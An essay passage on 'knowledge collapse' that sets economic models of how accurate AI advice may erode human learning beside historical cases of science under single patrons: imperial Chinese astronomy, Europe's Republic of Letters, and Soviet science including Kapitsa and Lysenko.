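People gain both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about her patient and also notices something that would help other doctors. She makes the effort for the patient's sake. Her own addition to shared knowledge is too small to affect her work, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to study. Economists call such an unrewarded benefit to others an externality.

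Then an AI begins giving accurate advice about each patient. The doctor gains less from her own effort, because improving an already good answer brings little benefit. She studies less, other doctors do the same, and they add fewer observations to the shared stock of general knowledge. Meanwhile, older knowledge in that stock goes out of date as the world changes. As the stock shrinks, context-specific knowledge becomes less useful, and people have even less reason to learn.

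The model measures the stock by its precision, X, which is high when people's shared estimate has little uncertainty. If people's learning adds precision H in one period, and change in the world adds uncertainty D, the next period's stock is

1 / (D + 1/(X + H)).

With D = 0.1, for example, people have to add 5 units in every period to keep the stock at 5.

The stock can vanish if the elasticity of effort is above 4, but not if it is below 4. This elasticity measures how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Suppose the stock is already very low and then falls to a hundredth of its size. The reward for effort falls to about a tenth, and the effort needed to maintain the stock falls to about a ten-thousandth. If the elasticity is 3, people's effort falls only to about a thousandth. That is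 a smaller fall than in the effort needed, so once the stock is low enough, it starts to grow again. If the elasticity is 5, people's effort falls to about a hundred-thousandth, which is a larger fall than in the effort needed, and the stock dwindles to nothing.

When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate advice reduces the stock of general knowledge but cannot make it collapse. When the elasticity is above 4, a society can keep a high stock if it starts with enough general knowledge; otherwise it loses all of it. More accurate advice raises the amount such a society needs to start with, and beyond a certain accuracy it loses all its general knowledge, however much it started with. In both cases, long-run welfare first rises and then falls as the advice becomes more accurate.

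In the collapsed state, the AI's advice is as accurate as ever, but nobody knows enough to benefit from it. The assumption that people need knowledge to benefit fits an AI that advises them better than one that governs them. An AI that treated patients itself would not need a doctor who understood the disease, so treatments could go on working after the last person who understood them had retired.

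### Making advice worse on purpose

If AI advice can be too good, a government might deliberately make it less precise, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar call garbling. When collapse is possible, the best policy in their model is to first suppress all personal AI advice, so that people have to learn for themselves and the common stock of knowledge recovers. The government then allows advice again but permanently caps its precision at the level with the highest long-run welfare. A society whose stock is still large can skip the first step. If the stock is so low that it would shrink even without AI, the policy comes too late to prevent collapse.

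The cap would be hard to set safely. When very many people share their knowledge, the best level of precision is more than 80% of the level that causes complete collapse, so a regulator who exceeded the best level by a quarter would cause it.

Kallel and El Louadi object in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) that no developer has a reason to make its own product worse. A cap would therefore need an international agreement, which the countries that lead in AI would be reluctant to sign. Central control is an advantage here, since a single benevolent AI that gave all the world's advice would have no competitors to lose users to. But a cap would still harm people who need advice now. A patient with a treatable cancer, for example, would get a vaguer diagnosis than the AI could have given, so that medicine might know more in fifty years.

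Better sharing of what people learn is a gentler remedy, and in the model it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. But the precision a large society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share their knowledge. Doubling that precision would require a community of a thousand to grow to roughly a million.

### Who would keep learning?

Nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to differ widely between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to think about, so many will keep learning even when a machine gives good answers. People may also spend the effort they save on harder problems and publish what they find. If they did so systematically, the model's central mechanism would fail.

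There is some evidence of withdrawal. Kallel and El Louadi discuss research which found that the number of questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. They add that programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats. This could be just as bad for the common stock of knowledge, unless somebody collects what programmers learn there.

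They also propose to test the theory by checking whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. The result would be worth knowing, but it would not test the original equations, which hold the accuracy of the advice fixed.

Collapse is less likely in research than in medicine or programming. In the model, general knowledge is a by-product that earns its finder nothing, but scientists build careers by publishing it. As long as someone pays for general knowledge directly, its supply doesn't depend on people's private need for answers. In an AI-run order, the AI would be paying, so the incentive would last only as long as the AI thought human research was worth funding.

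The humanities scholar Hollis Robbins makes a related objection in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. Everyone in the collapse model belongs to a single generation, learns for private reasons and then disappears, whereas real societies have older people who teach. Robbins draws on work by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who found that in every human population studied, roughly a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still economically productive. Such people pass on general knowledge for the sake of their dependents and apprentices, and AI advice gives them no reason to stop. If even a small fraction of the population does this, they always add something to the stock of general knowledge, so zero is no longer a stable outcome.

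Robbins proposes creating posts for senior practitioners to audit and correct AI output. She rejects garbling outright, and compares the problem to feeding the young, which humans did not solve "by garbling the food supply to force children to forage."

Robbins's mathematical point is correct, but a stock of general knowledge above zero may still be very small. The teachers also need practical experience. A surgeon of seventy can teach because she spent forty years operating on patients. If today's thirty-year-old surgeons leave the hard cases to AI, they will have much less to teach when they are seventy. The teachers would preserve general knowledge for one generation, and for longer only if enough young people still learned by doing the work.

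In some models, a decline in investigation corrects itself. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, assumes that people can investigate a fact, which takes effort, or ask an AI, which takes almost none. The AI learns from what people write, and facts change, so its answers go out of date if too few people investigate. As its answers get worse, investigating becomes worthwhile again. If a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of investigating takes away 0.3, the AI ends up right 70% of the time, which makes asking it and investigating equally worthwhile. If 5% of facts change between one version of the AI and the next, and people write all the training text, about 12% of people have to keep investigating to maintain that accuracy.

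People are then no better off than if the AI had never existed. This is a version of a paradox that Alan Rogers described in 1988 for people who copy one another. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky had already found it in simulations with an AI in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025). The paradox weakens under more realistic assumptions. When Le spread people's costs of finding out evenly between 0 and 0.6, the average payoff rose from 0.70 without AI to 0.84 with it. When everyone faced the original cost of 0.3 but could check an answer for 0.05 and investigate only if it was wrong, the payoff reached 0.93.

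Ignorance makes learning more rewarding in Le's model, because an unreliable AI is worth replacing with one's own work, but less rewarding in the collapse model, because details are useless without background knowledge. The self-correction in Le's model also requires people to suffer from wrong answers soon enough to change their habits. This happens with a bad recipe, but a biologist who accepts a false theory may not discover the error before she retires.

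Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, are more pessimistic. They assume that AI gets worse as more people use it, because it trains on its own output, and that its work is never better than a person's. They consider tasks that people would do even without AI, including scientific research. If the AI deteriorates so much that some people go back to doing the work themselves, everyone ends up worse off than if AI had never existed. If it doesn't deteriorate, AI never lowers welfare in their model.

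### If AI makes discoveries itself

In the basic collapse model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar extend the model to include synthetic data, which AI generates without human effort. They consider such data most useful where a machine can check its own results, as in games, searches for algorithms and formal proofs. In the extension, AI adds a fixed amount of precision to the common stock of general knowledge in each period, so some general knowledge survives even in the worst outcome. More accurate personal advice still lowers the stock, but a larger contribution from AI raises it. A larger contribution also raises human effort, because people with more general knowledge get more out of learning.

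In the stock formula with D = 0.1, people had to add 5 units each period to keep the stock at 5. If they all stopped learning and AI added those 5 units instead, the stock would stay at 5. If AI added only a sixth as much, the stock would settle at 2.5, half its old level.

Kallel and El Louadi say the model's most consequential and most vulnerable assumption is that AI creates no general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, the AI system whose predicted protein structures biologists everywhere can use. In their simplified version of the model, the stock of general knowledge grows as AI improves if AI's own discoveries outweigh the human effort it displaces. AI might also help people contribute more, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a publishable report. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar similarly let AI improve the pooling of human knowledge in another extension. They find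 that advice can still become too accurate if this improvement isn't too strong.

If AI does make discoveries, the prediction that general knowledge could fall to zero no longer holds. The claim that more capable AI must eventually leave people worse off becomes uncertain, because it treats the quality of advice and the rate of AI discovery as independent. The same advances would probably improve both, and the result would depend on whether better advice or faster discovery had the larger effect. The case for garbling AI advice also weakens, since a government that held back a system's advice might also hold back its discoveries.

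People will still learn less than would be best for everyone if part of the benefit goes to others, and good advice will still give them less reason to learn. Sharing human knowledge more widely still helps. The averaging model also still gives reason for caution about whose beliefs an AI learns from wherever the AI can't run an experiment and relies on opinion instead.

The models are least informative about human understanding, because they assume that everyone can use the common stock of knowledge without studying it. The economist Thiemo Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, points out that when AI shares knowledge without friction, people have less incentive to retrace the steps that produced it. If an AI made the discovery, perhaps no human has ever followed those steps. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is correct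 even if no mathematician understands it, but it cannot do the same for a theory about the causes of a disease. To check that theory, people would need knowledge that they no longer had much reason to acquire.

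## Imperial China and divided Europe

Models can show what a society would lose by relying on one judge or one source of advice, but not that any society has lost it. The best-known historical argument that this has happened compares Europe, which had many rulers at once, with China, which usually had one.

### Many rulers, one community of scholars

In 1742, the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that small states favour learning "by stopping the progress of authority as well as that of power." He thought a great reputation could stifle free thought as effectively as a king. But neighbouring states are jealous of one another and examine each other's ideas closely before accepting them. A mistaken fashion that spreads through one country is therefore likely to meet resistance in the next.

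The economic historian Joel Mokyr built on Hume's essay in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (2005), but he focused more on power than on opinion. He argued that many European rulers tried to suppress heterodoxy between 1450 and 1750 but failed because they could not act together. Even the Catholic powers were divided. In the 1550s, Pope Paul IV quarrelled with the Habsburgs, the strongest Catholic dynasty, and denounced as a heretic the cardinal leading the Catholic revival in England. Suppression worked better in Spain, where church and crown coordinated closely.

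In Europe, a thinker in trouble could move to another country. Thomas Hobbes and Hugo Grotius both took refuge in Paris, and René Descartes left France for the Netherlands. After the Sorbonne condemned a book by the philosopher Helvétius in 1758, he went to England and then to Potsdam, and by 1765 France had let him back. Rulers also competed for famous scholars, both for their advice and for the prestige they brought to court. The French crown, for instance, supported the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens. The ability to move and the competition among rulers made original thinking safer and more rewarding.

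Books could also get past censors. In a later column for VoxEU, Mokyr described how smugglers took Galileo's banned works out of Italy and publishers in Strasbourg and Leiden printed them. Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam put "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors.

Mokyr acknowledged in the same column that political division was not enough. India, the Middle East and Africa were also divided for much of their history, without the same results. He argued that Europe also had the advantage of a large shared audience. Writing a treatise on astronomy takes as much work for a hundred readers as for ten thousand, so a scholar confined to one small state has little reason to write one. European scholars could write for the whole continent because they shared Latin and a classical education, and later had printing presses and better postal services. They called their community the Republic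 of Letters.

Mokyr's explanation therefore depends on both conditions. If Europe had been a single empire, an author the emperor disliked would have had nowhere to go. If its states had been isolated from one another, the author would have been safe somewhere but would have had few readers or critics.

This combination also addresses a problem in Zollman's model, where scientists who shared every result sometimes gave up a good idea too soon. Members of the Republic of Letters read the same books but drew their incomes from different princes, churches and universities, so a patron could keep paying for work that most members thought was wrong.

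Mokyr's account fits Europe well but fits some other places less well. The medieval Islamic world seems to have met both conditions, since Arabic connected scholars who lived under many different rulers from Spain to Central Asia. In a 2005 paper, Mokyr suggests another difference, citing the historian Bernard Lewis's view that Islamic scholars came to believe that earlier sages had already found all useful knowledge. If such attitudes mattered, as they may well have, the number of rulers explains less.

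The stories of exile are also a biased sample, because historians remember the people who escaped and published, while nobody can count those who kept quiet. Spain is better evidence, because its scholars could have belonged to the same Republic of Letters, but its rulers were more successful at keeping new ideas out. However, Spain is only one country, and it differed from its neighbours in other ways.

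Mokyr's work, which won him half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, also set out to explain economic growth, and science is only part of that explanation. *Innovation as economic history* (Nuvolari, 2026) compares his work with a rival account by Robert Allen, who argues that Britain industrialised first because high wages and cheap energy made labour-saving machines profitable. If Allen is right, Europe's later wealth is weaker evidence that competing patrons are good for science.

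### The Chinese Bureau of Astronomy

Following one science through Chinese history avoids some of the problems of comparing whole civilisations. Astronomy suits this because emperors paid for it for two thousand years. They needed an official calendar, and they regarded an unpredicted eclipse as a bad omen. An Astronomical Bureau employed specialists in *li*, the mathematics of calendars, eclipses and planets, and in *tianwen*, the reading of omens in the sky. A rebel could use a bad omen against the throne.

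Morgan (2016), in *Doors Open and Shut*, found that outsiders contributed to this sensitive government work from the beginning. He collected the names that appear in the official histories' chapters on *li* for the years from 206 BCE, when the Han dynasty began, to 420 CE. Of the 117 people he found, 31% belonged to the Bureau, 5% were emperors, and 64% were professional outsiders, such as palace staff, civil administrators and soldiers. Almost a quarter of all the contributors held no post.

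These outsiders could send the emperor a finished work or a petition for reform. Emperors could also order a test of competing systems, commission new work or recruit people whose work they liked. Experts also debated each other in public. Astronomy had one main patron, but that patron heard from many people outside the Bureau.

Morgan's sample includes only people whom official historians chose to name, and it measures who took part, not how good their astronomy was. China also did not have a single government for all of those 625 years. The Han dynasty fell in 220, and rival states divided the country for most of the next two centuries.

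Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), the histories list 36 contributors in 289 years, or about 12 per century compared with 19 before. By then, a few families had come to dominate the directorship of the Bureau. The government also banned private study of omens and, later, private printing of calendars, but Morgan found that the families rose to power before the bans and controlled the Bureau longer and more directly than the throne did. Much of the closure therefore came from the experts themselves, since families that trained their own sons for the Bureau's posts had little reason to welcome competitors.

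Two of these families, one of Indian origin and one of Persian, were in charge of the Bureau, yet Morgan found surprisingly little trace of Indian or Persian astronomy in its work. He leaves the reason open.

Relying on a few families was also risky. The An Lushan rebellion of 755–763 scattered the hereditary specialists and left the Bureau without most of its staff. In 767, the emperor had to ask every county to report anyone, official or commoner, who understood the signs in the sky, though earlier governments had tried to keep that knowledge out of private hands.

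The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) went much further. According to the Ming writer Shen Defu, its first rulers exiled people who practised *li* to the frontier and executed those who created new systems. A law of 1373 barred the Bureau's staff from ever changing jobs. Their sons and grandsons had to study only astronomy and mathematics, and those who refused faced banishment. In Morgan's summary, an open meritocracy under the Han had become a closed, hereditary guild by the Ming.

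The law was harsher than its usual enforcement. In 1600, the Jesuit missionary Matteo Ricci reported that studying mathematics without the king's permission carried the death penalty, but that people no longer observed this law. Yet three years earlier, the authorities had imprisoned the scholar Xing Yunlu for practising astronomy privately. Both reports could be accurate, because officials may ignore a law for decades and still use it against a particular person. A cautious scholar would have to allow for that risk.

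### Two bureaus under one emperor

The Bureau did not have a complete monopoly, even inside the government. In 1271, China's Mongol rulers, the Yuan dynasty, founded a separate bureau for Muslim astronomers from Central and West Asia. Its collection included astrolabes, globes, Ptolemy's main treatise on astronomy and a Persian version of Euclid's geometry textbook, the *Elements*.

This formally gave China rival centres of astronomy, but the Muslim office worked separately from its Chinese counterpart, even after the government merged them in 1398. Morgan judges that it had little influence on astronomy in Chinese. Euclid's *Elements* had been in China for more than three hundred years by 1607, when Ricci's team produced the first Chinese translation that scholars could read and discuss.

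This supports Mokyr's second condition by showing what happened where it was not met. China had two groups of experts with different training, and their errors were presumably quite independent, but the groups gained little from each other because so few ideas passed between them. An AI-run order that maintained several differently built systems could waste them in the same way if each served its own department and none examined another's work.

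The separation wasn't total, however, and a comparison between the two groups helped to start the greatest reform in the history of Chinese astronomy.

### The reform of 1276

In the early 1270s, the Yuan's official system for calculating the movements of the heavens was a century old, and its errors had become obvious, especially compared with the predictions of Muslim astronomers. In 1274, Cao Zhengui, the head of the Bureau's mathematical section, petitioned the government to revise the system. Nine months later he had received no answer, so he petitioned again. He warned that the Bureau might throw important state business into confusion, but again nothing happened.

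Khubilai Khan finally approved a reform in 1276, as his armies were completing their conquest of southern China. He gave the work to a new office, led by scholars connected to his late adviser Liu Bingzhong. The office borrowed thirty astronomers from the Bureau, including Cao, and sent observers to many parts of the empire. It produced the Season-Granting System, arguably the most precise astronomical system in the Chinese tradition.

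Khubilai got a better system within a few years of wanting one, which is a strong counterexample to the claim that a single patron slows science. No small state could have sent observers across so wide an area, and few could have paid for so many astronomers.

But the reform also depended on people who had not entered astronomy in the usual way. The new office was separate from the Bureau whose system it replaced. Posts in the Yuan Bureau were not hereditary, and commoners could enter by examination. Qi Lüqian, who was better at calculation than the other students of the period, had begun learning astronomy at home at eleven.

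The reformers had also learned their astronomy in a divided country. For more than a century before the conquest, the Jin dynasty had ruled the north and the Song dynasty the south, each with its own astronomers. Most of the reform's leaders came from the north, and many of those who joined in 1279 came from the south. Unification may have brought together skills that rival courts had developed separately. If so, the empire could not easily repeat the benefit, because it had abolished the rival courts.

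Cao's career shows two dangers of having a single patron. When the government ignored his petition, he had nobody else to send it to. Some years later, he cast horoscopes for a powerful minister. The minister's corruption came to light after he was assassinated, and the government executed Cao for encouraging the minister's disloyalty. A benevolent AI would have no reason to execute an astronomer for casting horoscopes, but it could still leave a sound proposal unanswered for two years because it was attending to something else.

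The Ming dynasty kept the Season-Granting System under another name, with only minor changes, until the dynasty fell in 1644. The system deserved to be adopted in 1280, but it remained official for more than three and a half centuries, and for much of that time the law forbade private scholars to build a better one.

### Unity or closure?

| Period | Was China united? | Could outsiders contribute to astronomy? | Outcome |
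|---|---|---|---|
| 206 BCE–420 CE | Mostly until 220, then mostly divided | Yes, through petitions, tests and debates | 117 named contributors, about 19 per century |
| Tang, 618–907 | Mostly | Less than before, as a few families ran the Bureau | 36 named contributors, about 12 per century |
| Yuan, 1271–1368 | From 1279 | Yes, through examinations and a new office | Season-Granting System |
| Ming, 1368–1644 | Yes | Not legally, though enforcement weakened | Same system kept in use |

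Political unity alone does not seem to have harmed astronomy, which did well under the unified Yuan dynasty and was open to outsiders under the Han. Among the unified dynasties, astronomy did worst under the one that made private practice a crime. This suggests that closing the field to outsiders was the more direct cause of harm, although four periods are too few to be sure.

Medicine is a useful comparison because private physicians under the same Ming emperors faced no such ban. Elman's chapter *Ming Classification on the Eve of Jesuit Contact* describes Li Shizhen, who failed the provincial civil service examinations three times and turned to medicine, his family's trade. Li spent decades correcting the standard reference works on drugs, which dated from the Song dynasty. He travelled through the provinces where the drugs came from, and his bibliography lists 932 titles. He described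 medical uses for maize and sweet potatoes, which had recently arrived from the Americas, and reported on syphilis, then a new disease in China.

A printer in Nanjing published Li's *Systematic Materia Medica* in 1596, three years after his death. Eight reprints followed in the seventeenth century, and a Japanese edition appeared in 1637. Elman estimates that a popular book of the time could reach about five million readers and their families. China had a single government but a very large market for ideas, so Li could rely on the book trade instead of the emperor. But medicine differed from astronomy in other ways too, particularly because a new drug did not threaten the throne as a bad omen did.

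Even a closed institution could recover. Chang (2015), in *Chinese Hereditary Mathematician Families of the Astronomical Bureau, 1620-1850*, studied the families who staffed the Bureau under the next dynasty, the Qing. These families were willing to abandon the traditional Chinese system for European Jesuits' methods if the government rewarded them properly. Family connections contributed to stagnation in the late eighteenth century. But in the first half of the nineteenth, an able superintendent named Jingzheng enforced regular examinations, which revived competition and removed incompetent members of even the most distinguished families.

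A central authority can therefore create competition inside its own institutions, but the Bureau had to wait for someone like Jingzheng. Sah and Stiglitz's result about centralised appointments applies here, since the quality of an institution with one superintendent depends on how good that person is.

Unity still mattered because it left astronomers with fewer places to go when a court restricted their work. If a French court had imprisoned an astronomer for working privately, his colleagues could have moved to Leiden, but Xing Yunlu's colleagues had no second Chinese court to move to. China did have neighbours, as a worldwide order would not, and astronomical systems could survive or spread abroad without official Chinese support. Japan used one Tang system for more than 800 years, although China had replaced it after 70. Another system, which no Chinese bureau ever adopted for its official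 calendar, spread to Buddhist monks in Japan and to the Persian astronomer al-Tusi.

### Did Chinese science stagnate at all?

Many historians now reject the question of why Chinese science "failed", which the comparison with Europe was meant to answer. In *Some Comparative Issues in the World History of Science and Technology*, Elman argues that the question can suggest interesting lines of research but makes for misguided history. It treats Europe's course as normal and everything else as a departure that needs explaining. He points out that in the seventeenth century, Europeans were still trying to learn how the Chinese made silk and porcelain.

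Elman particularly objects to the common story that Chinese mathematics and astronomy declined steadily from about 1300 until the Jesuits arrived. Later research has found that Ming scholars were already concerned with mathematics and calendar reform, and that the Jesuits knew little about Chinese studies of nature. Ricci remarked that mathematics brought no honours in China, unlike the philosophy that led to high office. His remark is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese mathematicians were doing. These findings also suggest that the Ming ban did less harm than its wording implies.

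China's limited knowledge of European science was partly due to its reliance on the Jesuits, not just to any unwillingness to learn from abroad. The Jesuits misrepresented European astronomy to suit their religious aims and gave contradictory accounts of Copernicus's theory. When their mission collapsed in the mid-eighteenth century, China lost its main source of European science. Chinese scholars did not learn about Newton's mathematical methods until after the Opium War of 1839–1842.

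Elman presents these facts as reasons not to blame Chinese culture or the Chinese state. They also show what can happen when people depend on a single source. A reader in Amsterdam who doubted one account of Copernicus could buy another. Chinese readers who could not read European languages had to accept what the Jesuits told them, and had few other sources once the Jesuits were gone.

The historian Nathan Sivin was even more sceptical. In *Why the Scientific Revolution Did Not Take Place in China* (1982), he complained that he heard no question more often than the one in his title, and that people formed firm opinions on it with little critical attention to the evidence. He concluded that historical research cannot answer it. His conclusion is reasonable because an event that never happened leaves no records, and almost any difference between China and Europe can be offered as the cause.

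Sivin also argued that China did have a scientific revolution in the eighteenth century, by the criteria historians of science use, but that it lacked the social consequences people expect of one. If he was right, a unified empire did not prevent a deep change in scientific thought, and China differed from Europe more in what society did with new knowledge than in whether anyone found it.

These objections seriously weaken the argument made by writers from Hume to Mokyr, which depends on China having fallen behind because of its political system. They weaken Morgan's history of the Bureau less, because it compares China with itself at different times. Morgan's evidence, though, is about who was allowed to contribute. A fall in the number of outsiders makes it more likely that discovery slowed, but does not show by how much.

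### Low taxes and large disasters

Unity also affected science indirectly, through wealth and war. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) traces China's unity and Europe's division to geography. China faced one severe threat, from the nomads of the northern steppe, and a single large army was the cheapest defence. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions, which favoured several separate armies. In the paper's statistical analysis of Chinese history, each additional nomadic attack per decade raised the long-run probability of political unity by 6 to 8 percentage points.

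Their model predicts that a unified empire will be cheaper to run in peacetime because its regions do not have to arm against each other. This is consistent with tax records from 1750, when governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person in Europe and about 12 in China. These taxes equaled 27% of the cost of bare subsistence in Europe and 6% in China. European governments spent much of the money on war. Chinese families therefore kept more of their income and could spend some of it on books and schooling.

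Unity also left China more exposed to a single disaster, because the whole country suffered when an invader or rebellion broke the empire's defences. China's population fell by about 30 million during the Mongol conquest, and by up to another quarter when the Yuan dynasty collapsed. Before 1750, China had five wars that killed more than five million people each, and Europe had two. After the fall of Rome, Europe's population collapsed across the continent only once, during the Black Death.

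Ko and colleagues suggest that these disasters help to explain why China, for long periods the world's largest economy, did not industrialise first. Before modern records, much technical knowledge existed only in people's memories and skills. It accumulated slowly as the population grew and disappeared quickly when skilled people died. Repeated collapses would have interrupted this accumulation more often in China than in Europe. Ko and colleagues call this a conjecture, and they did not measure inventions or lost techniques.

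Elman reports that the production of encyclopedias fell sharply between 1350 and 1450, a century of war and falling population, then boomed in the sixteenth century. The early part of the supposed Ming decline may therefore owe as much to war as to the emperors' treatment of scholars.

The steppe could have caused both the unity and the disasters, which is a problem for the argument. China might have lost just as many people to the Mongols if ten kingdoms had faced them separately. Ko and colleagues give a partial answer. They find that population varied about as much in Europe as in China before 400, when empires ruled both, and between 400 and 600, when both were divided. A clear difference appeared only after China reunited while Europe stayed divided. But the population figures for those centuries are rough guesses, often a hundred years apart.

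The finding has mixed implications for science. Competition between states brought Europe heavy taxes and many deaths, and the Thirty Years' War had a death toll on the scale of China's worst conflicts. An AI-run order could avoid that spending and put the money into research. It would also be less exposed to the loss of knowledge that Ko and colleagues describe, because digital copies of what people know can survive the people. Copies would not help if the disaster were a fault in the system that decided which research to continue, since every laboratory would receive the same bad decision at once.

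## Soviet science under a single patron

The Ming emperors controlled astronomy but left medicine to private physicians and the book trade. The Soviet government funded all the sciences, approved the people who ran them and owned the presses that printed their results. Scientists who lost its favour had almost nowhere else to work or publish. In 1948 the government stopped most teaching and research in genetics, yet it also supported some of the best physics and mathematics in the world.

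### Institutes, posts and patrons

The Academy of Sciences, a network of several hundred institutes, was the main organisation for basic research. *Science in the New Russia*, an article by the American historian Loren Graham in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how it worked. The central government funded the Academy, which passed the money to its institutes in block grants. There were no individual grants to apply for and no organised peer review, so institute directors decided whose work went ahead, and young scientists and university teachers had great difficulty getting support.

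This system took shape in the 1930s. Before then, several state agencies ran research institutes and competed for influence over science, as the historian Alexei Kojevnikov explains in *President of Stalin's Academy*. Between 1928 and 1932, the government forced several rounds of elections on the Academy of Sciences to enlarge its membership and bring it under political control. The government moved the Academy to Moscow in 1934, and by 1939 the Academy had in effect become a ministry of basic research. The industrial ministries ran applied research, and the education ministry ran the universities.

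This division meant that scientists could sometimes change employers. The physicist Dmitry Rozhdestvensky worked at an optical institute whose ministry thought he did too much basic research. After officials declined some of his proposals, he took his laboratory to Leningrad University. But all these employers answered to the same party leaders, so moving didn't help a scientist whose work the leaders themselves opposed.

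The party usually controlled posts by approving candidates behind the scenes. When the Academy elected the physicist Sergei Vavilov as its president in 1945, he was the only candidate, everyone knew the leadership had approved him, and he received 92 of the 94 votes. Institutes often paired a scientist with a Communist. Vavilov managed the science at one institute as deputy to a party official, and he directed another with a Communist as his deputy.

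In return, the state funded science generously and could act quickly. Kojevnikov, in *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity*, reports that even scientists who disliked the Bolsheviks were amazed at how promptly they approved proposals that would have spent years in the tsar's bureaucracy. The geochemist Aleksandr Fersman led a state-funded expedition north in 1920, during the Civil War. His teams eventually found copper, nickel and the world's richest source of apatite, a phosphorus ore, in the mountains beyond the Arctic Circle. The historian David Holloway (2019) writes in *Science, Technology, and Modernity* that by the 1930s the Soviet Union may have been spending a larger share of its income on research and development than any other country. Bernal drew on the Soviet example when he argued for planned research.

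### Kapitsa and his letters

The career of the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa shows what dependence on this patron was like for a scientist it valued highly. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991), an earlier study by the same historian, whose surname is spelled differently there, covers it in detail. Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years when he visited home in 1934 and Soviet officials refused to let him leave. They built him an institute in Moscow and bought copies of his Cambridge equipment, but he could not resume experiments until the autumn of 1936. Within about a year he had discovered superfluidity, the ability of very cold liquid helium to flow without friction.

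In a letter to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, Kapitsa compared Soviet science to a pet that a child torments "with the best intentions". He expected the child to grow up, and decided to help by criticising the authorities directly. He wrote 45 letters to Stalin and about 50 each to several other senior officials. Some were rude. He told one deputy prime minister that the government had stolen a violin from a neighbour and then used it to hammer nails into a wall.

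These connections saved lives. In February 1937, the police released the theoretical physicist Vladimir Fock within days of arresting him, after Kapitsa wrote to Stalin and another official. Lev Landau, the leading theorist at Kapitsa's institute, spent a year in prison before a second letter got him out. Kapitsa argued only that the country needed the prisoner's work and never questioned whether such arrests were just. He failed to help several other physicists and an astronomer, and many scientists had no one like him to write for them.

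Kapitsa also needed political help to get a machine built. In 1938 he designed a turbine that made it easier to produce oxygen from liquid air. The government ordered a Moscow factory to make ten by the end of 1939, but the factory already had quotas to meet and nothing to gain from a new product. The first turbine did not run until the summer of 1940, after Kapitsa had turned his government contacts, the newspapers and the factory's own party members against its managers. In a country with competing manufacturers, he could have taken the design to another factory.

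Instead, Kapitsa asked for power, and in 1943 the government created a central department for oxygen and put him in charge of it. Two years later, it absorbed a competing department, whose head had complained to Stalin that Kapitsa behaved like a monopolist and obstructed every low-temperature machine except his own. The rival had an obvious interest in making this charge, but it is plausible, because even an inventor with good ideas had a reason to seek a monopoly in a system with only one customer.

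Kapitsa then quarrelled with Lavrenty Beria, the former police chief who ran the atomic bomb project, and in 1946 he lost all his official posts. He kept doing physics at his country house and eventually returned to his institute. But he never resumed the low-temperature research that his dismissal interrupted, according to the Kapitza Institute's *Pyotr Leonidovich Kapitza*. He received the Nobel Prize in 1978 for his work in that field.

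### How Lysenko won and lost

Genetics fared much worse, although *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes the Soviet field as among the world's best in the 1920s. Nikolai Vavilov, Sergei's brother and the field's most famous member, visited about 50 countries to collect seeds for plant breeding. More than 2,000 people attended a national congress of geneticists and breeders in January 1929. The government supported the field because it expected better crops.

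In the late 1920s Stalin began forcing peasants onto collective farms, which led to an agricultural crisis and hunger. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a peasant family, offered a quick remedy he called vernalisation. Farmers would chill the seeds of winter crops and sow them in spring, which he claimed would greatly increase harvests. Scientists in several countries had already studied the technique without finding that it raised yields.

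In November 1929, four leading specialists wrote in a national farming newspaper that vernalisation was promising but needed comprehensive testing first. The government nevertheless ordered its immediate use in 1931, and nobody else had authority over the fields. If several agencies, or the farmers themselves, had been free to decide, some would probably have waited for the tests, and their harvests would have provided a comparison. A freer press would not have added much at this stage, since the specialists had been able to publish their warning.

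About six million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Geneticists were promising new crop varieties in four or five years, and Lysenko said he could produce them in two or three. Holloway points out that Lysenko's methods also spared the state from distributing new seed to collective farms in a chaotic countryside every year, as the geneticists' hybrids would have required, and that they implied no criticism of collectivisation. Holloway argues that the government thus turned a crisis in agriculture into a crisis in biology. A free press could have interfered with this by reporting the famine and its causes, which had little to do with genetics.

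By 1935 vernalisation had proved extremely laborious, and it sometimes reduced the share of seeds that sprouted. Lysenko blamed these problems on enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin. The party's newspapers printed his political accusations against the geneticists, and the agency responsible for checking his results had also ordered the technique into use. An independent newspaper could have printed the germination figures beside his promises, and a second funder could have stopped paying for the technique while the first continued.

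Between 1936 and 1938, the state shot 12 of the 52 full members of the national academy of agricultural sciences on false charges. Lysenko became its president in 1938. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943. Borinskaya and colleagues say that a formal complaint from Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent prompted the arrest. Kojevnikov notes that the secret police reviewed their files in 1964 and told the party that Lysenko was not responsible. But Khrushchev, who supported Lysenko, was still in power, so their finding deserves little trust.

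Protecting scientists from the police would have taken independent courts or an open border, and another funder could not have done it. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a Russian geneticist working in the United States, was safe, and in 1946 he translated one of Lysenko's books so that his colleagues could judge it for themselves.

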